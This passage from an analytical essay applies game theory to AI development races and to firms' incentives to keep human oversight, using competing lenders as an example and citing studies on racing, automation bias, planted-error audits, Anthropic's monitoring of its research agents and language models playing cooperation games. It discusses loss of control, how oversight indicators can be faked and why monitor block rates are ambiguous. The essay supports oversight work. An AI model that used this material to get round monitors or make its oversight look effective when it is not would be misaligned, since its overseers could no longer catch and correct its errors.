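Just above the crossover, restraint requires almost complete trust. In this model, a side should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least (1 − p)W/(p|D|). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that sees a 10% risk must be certain that its rival will hold back. At 15% it must be 63% sure, and mutual restraint becomes risk-dominant only at about 18%. The post does acknowledge that verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement.

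The side that worries less also has more influence than the post's discussion suggests. If one government puts the risk at 15% and the other at 5%, the second prefers to build regardless of what the first does. If the first knows this, it prefers to build too. The ratio of D to W is equally disputable. One reader of the post objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make winning far more valuable.

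Changing the model's other assumptions can produce two more games, deadlock and harmony. In deadlock, both sides prefer a race to a joint pause, so they have no reason to cooperate. This happens when the risk of disaster is very low and the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. In harmony, each side prefers to hold back whatever the other does. In the post's model, harmony arises only when disaster is certain, but according to the post, it could arise across a wide range of risks if the loser's AI could also get out of control.

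Harmony could also arise if competition makes each side less careful and so raises the risk of disaster. Suppose winning is worth W, disaster is worth −9W, and the risk of disaster is 15% when one side builds and 25% when both do. If the rival builds, holding back is worth −2.2W and joining in is worth −2.25W. Restraint becomes the dominant strategy, so neither side needs to trust the other. The risk that competition adds may therefore matter as much as the risk when only one side builds.

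### Pausing out of self-interest

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect, because a cautious side that still wins avoids disaster. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, a state that races gets ahead faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses has none. The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to a safe win, which has a value of 1.

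Applying Roussel and colleagues' formulas to two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty about the technology, gives a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each prefers to pause whatever the other does. A joint pause becomes risk-dominant when C reaches about 2.9. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the limits of 1.6 and 8.9 fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits makes restraint easier.

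When states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races, an outcome that equal states cannot reach. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races even if the leader pauses. Trust would not help here, because the laggard does not want to pause.

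The model's "moratorium" is milder than the word implies, because one of the states still obtains superintelligence safely after the joint pause and benefits from it. A ban that left both states without superintelligence would give up that benefit and be harder to sustain, unless the states were content with the status quo.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful, which would move them towards a joint pause. They cite expert letters, opinion polls and official action since 2023. The polls are snapshots and don't establish a trend, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the official measures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The argument has some more recent support, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies backed slowing frontier development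 to give safety work time to catch up. None of this evidence shows how a government would weigh the risk of disaster against the chance of winning the race when it had to choose.

### Losing control slowly

All these arguments hold only if the disaster strikes the party that caused it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on Roussel and colleagues' paper, contrasts a nuclear warhead, which endangers its owner mainly through the enemy's response, with an uncontrolled superintelligence, which endangers its developer directly.

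The danger then has the same effect as the penalty L has for the lenders. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, disaster ends both firms' profits, and as the risk rises, their game changes in the same sequence. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria. Above 1, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

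Delegation usually has no such moment of disaster. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe builds up gradually, as firms and governments come to depend less on people. Suppose each year a lender goes without reviewers adds to the chance that lenders eventually lose their whole business. A lender can avoid only the risk it adds itself, so only that risk acts as a penalty, and the risk its rival adds does not affect its choice.

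The penalty is likely to be small. A lender that earns 6 a year and has a δ of 0.9 is worth 60. If a year without review added five percentage points to the chance of losing the business at once, L would be 3, about the point where restraint becomes the lender's dominant strategy. If the loss came ten years later, L would be about 1, and the lenders would again face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm's own share of the danger would probably be much less than five points if many other firms were adding to it. The LessWrong post's ratios of 9 and 99 come from counting extinction as part of the loss, but a firm that looks only at its profits can't lose more than it is worth.

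A danger that appears only when everyone delegates would change the game in another way. Suppose each lender loses an extra 4 if both drop review, but neither does if at least one keeps it. A now prefers to keep review if B drops it, earning 1 instead of 0, but still prefers to drop review if B keeps it, earning 8. Each lender wants the other to pay for reviewers, so a lender that trusts the other to keep its reviewers has a reason to dismiss its own.

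The stag-hunt argument fits some military decisions much better than it fits lending. If two nuclear powers let software decide when to launch, an error by either could destroy both within hours. Each side would have a strong reason of its own to keep people in charge as long as it believed the other was doing so. Lenders face no comparable danger from their own software, so unless they are patient and can credibly threaten retaliation, they will hold back only if someone else penalizes them for delegating.

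## Observing how much human oversight a rival keeps

Retaliation protects human review only if a lender finds out that its rival has dropped it. The earlier calculations assumed that it finds out within a year. Suppose a lapse goes unnoticed for *k* years instead. The lender that dropped review earns 8 in each of those years and 4 a year afterwards, once its rival has dropped review too. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium only if

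δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the lenders' game the right side is 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79 if the rival takes three years to notice, and 0.94 if it takes twelve. A lender with a δ of 0.82 will keep review if its rival would retaliate within three years. If T rises to 10, the limit falls to two years.

A lender may also have only a fixed chance each year of discovering that its rival is cheating. Restraint is then an equilibrium if that chance is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 11% when δ is 0.9, 25% when it is 0.8 and 67% when it is 0.6. Patient lenders can therefore sustain restraint with rare inspections, provided that each inspection reveals whether the rival is cheating.

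### Slow news in a race to develop AI

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* examines how slow news affects two firms racing to develop a dangerous technology. A firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the risk of disaster disappears once both have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm continues while further progress would raise its profits at a higher percentage rate than the rate at which disaster might strike. The lower limit on where firms stop is the point where a monopolist would stop, and the upper limit is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed that the rival would never advance again. That assumption is too optimistic, so a firm that would stop even then has no good reason to continue.

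In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm stops between these limits. It does not pass the upper limit because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, now developing alone, will do best to stop too. It does not stop before the lower limit because the last firm still developing gains at least as much from progress as a monopolist would.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. With one set of parameter values, the lower limit is a technology level of about 1.9 and the upper limit is about 3.5. Both limits would be about 1.0 if the firms always split the prize equally, so competition takes the technology much further, though not indefinitely.

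Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing until disaster strikes. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop may also exist.

The paper's main numerical example is extreme. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% per period, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and disaster strikes after one period on average. If firms discount at 10%, stopping together is worth 10 times current profits, racing forever 1.18 times, and stopping without the rival ever finding out 0.74 times. Because racing is worth so much less than stopping together, it is self-enforcing only if news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach the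 other. With much milder rates of 5% and 1% for the effects on profits and 6% for disaster, the threshold is four periods.

When each firm learns quickly that the other has stopped, every equilibrium ends with both stopping, but they may go past the upper limit first. Each wants the other to stop first, because it earns extra profits until it learns that the other has stopped. A shorter delay reduces those profits but not the cost of both continuing, so neither firm is willing to hold out for long. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

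### Trust and the temptation to wait

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be of a type that never stops. In their extreme example, with an average delay of two periods, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. If that probability is below about 9%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Above 17%, the chance that two willing firms still race forever is limited in every equilibrium, and at 50% it is at most 4.4%.

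These trust levels are low only because the danger is so great. With the milder numbers, there is no middle zone, and the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each is about 80% sure of the other.

Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop, depending on how they coordinate. It helps when one firm stops first and relies on the other to follow. But when both are supposed to stop at a time they both expect, fast detection lets each firm continue briefly and stop only after checking that its rival has stopped. If both firms plan to do this, neither stops.

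In the extreme example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news about the rival takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average. Between 2.3 and about 0.56 periods, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping is possible again because one firm can risk stopping first. Clark (2026) discusses this result in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research, under the motto "trust, but verify". But at this level of trust, moderately fast verification prevents an agreement that would hold if verification were slower.

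### What carries over to lenders

The danger of slow news also applies to lenders, because the condition on δᵏ also compares an immediate gain with a delayed response. The two limits on technology do not apply, because lenders who delegate have no frontier at which to halt. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after firms stop. Firms already facing severe risk have less to protect, so they mind additional risk less. Lenders who expect harsh regulation for past refusals, whatever they do now, might likewise see less reason to restore review.

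The temptation to wait matters when two lenders have both dropped review and want to restore it. Suppose an expected penalty L of 2.5 has made their game a stag hunt, and they agree to restore review on 1 January. Each can rehire reviewers on that date or wait until it knows the other has.

If rehiring costs nothing, the speed of detection doesn't change how sure a lender must be that its rival will rehire. The lender should rehire on the agreed date if it is at least 50% sure, as in the one-year game. Faster detection reduces the loss from trusting the rival wrongly, because the lender can dismiss its reviewers again sooner, but it reduces the loss from waiting in the same proportion.

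That changes if a lender can't recover the cost of rebuilding its review team. With a cost of 1 and a δ of 0.9, a lender has to be 68% sure that its rival will keep its word if detection takes three years, and 79% sure if it takes one. Faster detection makes waiting cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the rebuilding cost the lender loses if the rival breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh's paradox therefore applies to delegation mainly when lenders are restoring review rather than keeping it. For lenders who still have their reviewers, faster detection only makes cheating less attractive.

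### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found another way information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

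Two quantities determine the risk. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). The range of possible capabilities, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
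|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are safest in both columns. A team that knows its own capability is low will cut corners to make up for it. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners when the other team is close behind. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, publishing both makes the race more dangerous in the first column and less dangerous in the second, where the teams care less about losing.

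The first column assumes that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and allows for luck. It finds that public information is less risky than private information unless small leads very reliably bring victory. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those that discover they are close. Not knowing a rival's progress can also drive a race, as it did in the Second World War, when the United States did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. The paper cites Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

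Some experimental evidence suggests that a team's position in a race affects its behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position, the opponent's behaviour and the first round. These findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance, and the race was short and highly simplified.

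All three studies concern knowledge of a rival's progress, not its restraint. A lender has more reason to keep its own reviewers if it learns that its rival still has 40, but if it learns that the rival's software has become much better, it may expect to lose customers and decide to cut costs. Lenders that want to sustain review should therefore reveal how they check decisions and, where possible, keep their software's performance secret. These two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a lender that reports how many AI errors its reviewers caught also reveals something about how often its AI is wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

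### Oversight on paper and in practice

A lender can see its rival's reviewers at their desks without knowing whether they correct anything. Nominal oversight is a human step that is formally in place, while effective oversight catches and corrects errors. If the AI wrongly refuses 5% of applicants and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 2% of applicants are still wrongly refused. If reviewers catch none, the figure stays at 5%, although the organisation chart looks the same.

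The difference gives lenders another way to defect. A lender can keep its reviewers but double their caseload or reward them for speed. It then formally keeps its promise, and its rival has little evidence that it defected.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Those given high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those given low-quality AI or none, according to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). The Tech Policy Press essay *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* adds that people in highly automated jobs gradually lose their ability to detect errors, especially when questioning the system is more trouble than checking seems to be worth.

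*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. So reviewers can be both inattentive and too ready to overrule the AI. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

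This finding complicates an agreement to review every refusal. If it holds for lending, two lenders could do better by concentrating their reviewers on uncertain cases, and a fall in the share of cases reviewed would not prove that either had defected. But this works only if the AI is right when it is confident. Reviewers who saw only the uncertain cases would miss confident mistakes about a group of borrowers poorly represented in the training data.

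### Why better AI makes reviewers more expensive

As an AI improves and its errors become rare, careful checking seldom changes anything, so reviewers have less reason to check carefully and a firm has to pay them more to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a firm may respond, even if human-AI collaboration would give the best results: it may delay using the better AI, rely on it entirely, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

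*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) states the result formally. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the firm pays reviewers in proportion to the number of their final decisions that are correct. If reviewers are indifferent to risk, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p* as *p* falls. More elaborate rules based on accuracy can slow this increase but not stop it. Random spot checks do not help, because the AI got most of the checked cases right.

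Suppose, as an invented example, that careful checking costs a reviewer $1 of effort per case and raises the chance of catching an AI error from zero to 80%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, checking corrects the final decision in 4% of all cases. The lender must then offer a bonus of at least $25 per correct decision to make checking worthwhile, and it pays that bonus on almost every case. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the bonus must be at least $250.

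Yin and colleagues propose that the firm make the AI give a wrong answer in a small, known share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If the lender in the example plants errors in 5% of cases and pays $25 for each one caught, checking again earns the reviewer $1 per case on average. That cost does not rise as the AI improves, although the lender also has to create the test cases. Yin and colleagues tested the idea on real data sets, but their simulated reviewers respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so the tests do not show how employees would behave.

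A lender might also pay reviewers for correcting the AI's mistakes instead of for overall accuracy. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, the lender makes the loan and eventually learns whether the borrower repays. A bonus for each of these loans that is repaid would avoid paying reviewers for decisions the AI got right. But repayment can take years, and the bonus would give reviewers a reason to reverse refusals they had not examined properly.

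For two competing lenders, the paradox makes restraint harder to sustain as it also becomes harder to observe. Better AI makes effective oversight more expensive, so a lender saves more by letting it lapse, while nominal oversight may cost the same as before.

### What a rival could check

The table compares six indicators that lenders could share with each other. The entries are judgements about a lender like those in the example.

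| Indicator | Cost of collecting it | How a lender could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions made without a person | Low, because the software can count them | Have a person approve cases in batches |
| Time spent on each case | Low | Leave files open on the screen |
| Override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers reverse | Low | Reverse borderline cases that hardly affect profits |
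| Number of reviewers | Low, and partly visible from outside | Give reviewers other work |
| Logs of each review | Moderate, because someone has to read them and protect borrowers' privacy | Let software write the reasons |
| Share of planted errors caught | High, because someone has to create realistic cases | Warn reviewers which cases are tests |

The first indicator is a natural starting point because it measures delegation directly, but it captures only nominal oversight. An automated decision counts as reviewed even if an employee only clicked to approve it.

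Staffing is informative because it limits how much attention each case can receive. Ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year can spend an average of at most 9.6 minutes on each of 100,000 refusals. If refusals triple and the team stays the same size, the maximum falls to 3.2 minutes, regardless of what reviewers record. AI can add to reviewers' workload in this way even if no one decides to weaken review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, as Claude writes more of the code.

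Override rates are easy to misread. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so they override 3% of decisions. A fall to 0.6% could mean that the AI's error rate has dropped to 1% and reviewers still catch 60% of the errors. It could also mean that the AI is no better and reviewers now catch only 12% of its errors. A rival who sees only the override rate cannot tell which has happened, and retaliating in the first case would end review for no reason.

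Logs can help resolve that doubt if they record what the reviewer looked at and why the decision changed. They are less useful for approvals, which are the great majority of reviews, because a careful reviewer and a careless one may both record that they agreed.

Planting errors is the only one of the six that directly measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, and a small number is enough to detect a large lapse. Suppose an inspector plants 50 errors a year and requires reviewers to catch at least 20. A team that catches 60% of errors would fail less than once in 500 years, a much lower rate of false alarms than the 5% a year that did so much damage under permanent punishments. A team that catches 20% would pass about as rarely. Distinguishing a 60% team from a 50% team would take many more planted errors.

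The test's value depends on how secret and realistic it is. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing old mistakes that someone has already corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers but may look unnatural. Old mistakes are realistic but limited in number, especially in lending, since a lender seldom learns that a refusal was wrong. An inspector could use invented applicants with clearly sound finances, which would harm no real borrower but would test only for obvious errors.

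A rival would also have to trust whoever ran the test. A lender that plants its own errors can tell its staff where they are, so the result would be more credible if it came from an outside auditor or from evaluators working inside the firm.

### Anthropic's measure of its own delegation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how far it delegates to its own AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

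According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

The index measures delegation, not the quality of oversight. AL4 requires a person to supervise, but the rating does not depend on how many of Claude's errors that person catches. The work could get the same rating whether the supervisor studies every result or only glances at the summary.

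Anthropic also published figures on monitoring, which come closer to measuring effective oversight. An automated monitor checks every action by its research agents before the action takes effect. Of more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. These figures have the same weakness as a lender's override rate, because a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Only tests with known errors could show which is true.

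Results also depend heavily on the method used. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. That survey asked people about their own work, while the index rates tasks from records, so comparing the two figures would not show a trend. Anthropic's February risk report cited another survey of model use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that this survey's results were weak evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

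Relying on work records avoids some of these problems but creates others. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish similar measurements, but without common definitions, a company that reported 15% might be delegating less than Anthropic or just counting differently. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics.

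Competitors can learn about both restraint and progress from the index. The lack of any work at AL5 could reassure a company that was willing to keep people in charge if others did. But that company can also see from the rise to 26% in six months how quickly Claude has become useful for building better AI, and a competitor that thinks it is falling behind may delegate more of its own research in response.

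## Conditional commitments among rivals

Retaliation deters a lender from dropping review only if the lender cares enough about later years and expects its rival to notice. Lenders could avoid the first requirement and ease the second by making binding commitments before they choose, but whether this works depends on the kind of promise they make.

A pledge is a public statement that a lender will keep its reviewers. It changes none of the payoffs, so the lender still gains by breaking it. A binding commitment makes breaking the promise impossible or worse for the lender than keeping it. But if A alone binds itself, B still does best to drop review, which leaves A with a payoff of 1. A conditional commitment is a binding promise to keep review if named others do too. In the lenders' game, it adds a third choice, "review if you do, otherwise delegate".

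| | B keeps review | B drops review | B commits conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 6, 6 | 1, 8 | 6, 6 |
| A drops review | 8, 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A commits conditionally | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |

If both lenders commit conditionally, both keep review and earn 6. A lender that dropped review would release the other from its promise and earn only 4, so neither gains by switching. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, even if the lenders meet only once and care nothing about the future.

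Mutual delegation is also still an equilibrium. If B drops review whatever happens, A earns 4 whether it drops review or commits conditionally, so it has no reason to change. But this equilibrium is much easier to leave than the one in the stag hunt. There, with a penalty of 2.2, a lender had to be 80% sure that its rival would keep review before keeping it was worthwhile. Here, if B will either commit conditionally or drop review, any chance that B will commit is enough, because A loses nothing by committing if B drops review. If drafting and signing the commitment cost 0.2, A would need to be 10% sure that B would commit.

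If two lenders each promise to keep review if the other does, both can drop it without breaking their promises. To avoid this, each promise has to depend on whether the other lender has made the same promise, which anyone can check before the year begins. The promises must also be binding. If a lender can sign, secretly dismiss its reviewers and lose nothing until the other finds out, the arrangement is only a grim trigger, and cooperation depends on patience and detection as much as before.

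### Contracts and mediators

A contract with payments can make the promise binding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a contract as a set of transfers between players that depend on what each does and add up to zero. Suppose both lenders sign a contract under which a lender that drops review pays its rival 3.5. A lender that drops review alone then earns 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, less than the 6 it earns if both keep review. A lender that keeps review alone earns 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, more than the 4 it earns if both drop it. Each lender therefore does better by keeping review, whatever the other does. A fine of 3.5 would have the same effect, but the contract gives the money to the lender that kept review alone, which would otherwise have earned 1.

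Both lenders have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed in 2005 that payments each player promises without needing the other's agreement do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The need for acceptance also lets a lender hold out for better terms. B could refuse to sign unless A paid it 1.5 a year. That would leave A with 4.5 and B with 7.5, and A would still be better off than without the contract.

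A mediator, by contrast, acts for the players who sign up, and announces in advance what it will do for each combination of signatories. Two lenders could hand control of their review teams to an outside bureau, which would keep both teams working if both lenders signed and dismiss the team of a lender that signed alone. If both sign, each earns 6. If only one signs, the lender that stayed out earns 1 if it keeps its review team and 4 if it drops it, so neither lender gains by staying out. The bureau prevents a breach instead of charging for it afterwards, but lenders must trust it with their staff and their customers' files.

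### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to make commitments conditional without an outside party. Each player submits a computer program to choose its action, and each program can read the other's code first. A lender could submit a program that keeps review if the other program is identical to it and drops review otherwise. If both lenders submit this program, both keep review. If only one does, its program drops review, and the other lender earns at most 4.

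This version is brittle, since two programs with the same purpose fail to cooperate if they differ by a comma. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier design in 2019. His program usually simulates the other program and copies its choice, but with a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation. This stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 5%, two such programs always keep review, while a rival that always drops review earns 4.2 on average against one of them, well short of 6.

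Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved in 2010 that in a two-player game, conditional commitments can support any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, some of the possible agreements are very lopsided.

Software can carry out only part of a promise about human review. A lender's program can send every loan refusal to a person, and a rival's program can verify this from the code. But the code doesn't reveal whether that person pays attention. The lender would also have to show its rival at least some of the software it uses to compete.

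### Agreements that start only when enough have joined

With more than two rivals, a commitment can depend on how many others join. Negotiators often write this condition into treaties as a minimum-participation clause. For instance, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals was to take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

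Suppose ten lenders each earn 4 if none keeps review. Keeping review costs a lender 2 and raises the earnings of each of the other nine by 0.5. If all ten keep review, each earns 6.5, but any one of them would gain 2 by being the only one to drop it.

Now suppose they sign a pact that takes effect only if at least six join. With exactly six members, each member earns 4.5. If one left, the pact would lapse and the member that left would earn 4, so all six stay. Each of the four outsiders earns 7 and would earn 5 if it joined, so none joins. The pact is stable, but outsiders earn more than members.

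A clause requiring all ten to sign removes that reward. Each lender then chooses between earning 6.5 with the pact and 4 without it. But any lender can block the pact. A lender whose software is so good that reviewers would cost it 5 instead of 2 earns only 3.5 inside the pact, so it will refuse unless the others pay it to join. A lower threshold lets the pact take effect despite a few refusals, but it also allows some free riding. Neither version deals with a lender that enters the market after the others have signed.

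### Voluntary commitments in a race to develop AI

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when rivals can choose whether to commit at all. In its model, two teams race to develop AI for a large prize. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but a team that takes the risk may cause a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the teams do best collectively by taking risks when the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Above 78%, safety is best collectively and becomes the norm without intervention. Between those figures, safety is still better collectively, but unsafe work spreads.

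Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever teams earn more. Before each race, the two teams may sign an agreement to work safely. A team that signs and then works unsafely is slowed down by a sanction from either the other team or an institution. A team that doesn't sign may take risks without punishment. The researchers compared this arrangement with one that punished all unsafe work.

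At low risk, punishing everyone did harm when sanctions slowed the target much more than the punisher, because they suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the teams. With voluntary commitments, teams that openly declined to commit became the most common type at low risk. At moderate risk, the most common type was a team that committed, worked safely with others that had committed, punished those that broke their commitment, and took risks against everyone else. Unsafe work at moderate risk was also rarer than under punishment alone. Some teams that broke their commitment survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed them.

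The successful strategy is the lenders' conditional commitment with a sanction added, so the model's logic partly applies to lenders. The favourable conclusion about opting out does not apply, because Han and colleagues count only the teams' own gains and losses as social welfare, whereas a lender that openly declines to review refusals harms applicants who have no say. The model also pairs teams off, so a committed team can take risks against one rival and work safely with the next, but a lender can't keep its reviewers when competing with one bank and drop them when competing with another.

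### Language models playing the games

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation in the same experiments. They had six AI language models, including one model both with and without its reasoning switched on, play four games in which selfish choices make everyone worse off: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a game about trusting a partner to share a return, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price claims. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

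For contracts and mediation, each model first drafted a proposal. The players then voted, and the winning proposal applied if they accepted it. The table shows average welfare on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers let models that scored better become more common in the population. They could not calculate that column for reputation.

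| Mechanism | Average welfare, all models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation and that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them. For repetition and the fuller kind of reputation, the cooperation result holds if the game is likely enough to continue. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the models played.

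Contracts did better partly because they needed only one good draft. Once a sound contract won the vote, nearly every model accepted it, and choosing how to act was then easy. Weaker models often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so would have benefited them. The gains from contracts were uneven, though. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The paper says Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts.

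These results are weak evidence about whether firms would reach such agreements. The experimenters' software enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, and every player saw exactly what the others had done. A lender would have to prove in court that its rival's review team had stopped paying attention. The instructions also gave the models the payoffs, whereas a lender has to guess what restraint is worth to itself and its rival. The models had no shareholders or lawyers, and no law forbade them to make a deal. The findings are limited even as evidence about software, since the models date from 2024 and 2025.

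*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a less tidy simulation that reversed part of the ranking. Eighteen agents, all run by one language model, produced and bartered goods for 200 rounds while the researchers gradually added traders programmed to cheat. Honest agents gained 1,209 points on average when they could only talk, 1,556 when they could use a mediator and 1,130 when they could sign contracts with a penalty for breach.

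The contracts did worse than talk alone because agents often avoided them. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let another 725 expire, and they breached 21% of those that came due. Total trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the exact ranking may be luck. But honest traders had to take several extra steps for protection they often didn't need, and contracts among firms could plausibly fail for the same reason.

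### When everyone can see who will not defect

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which an unconditional binding commitment can destroy its own appeal. People meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and want to cooperate if they think the other person will. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Each person chooses either an unconstrained AI or a "moral AI" that cannot defect, and everyone can see that choice.

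The model can be applied to the lenders' payoffs by assuming that mutual restraint gives a willing lender extra satisfaction worth 3. Without the moral AI, willing lenders keep review only if they make up at least 75% of the market. When the moral AI is available, some willing lenders adopt it once willing lenders make up more than 37.5% of the market. Adopting it proves that a lender will keep review, so other willing lenders keep review when they meet that lender.

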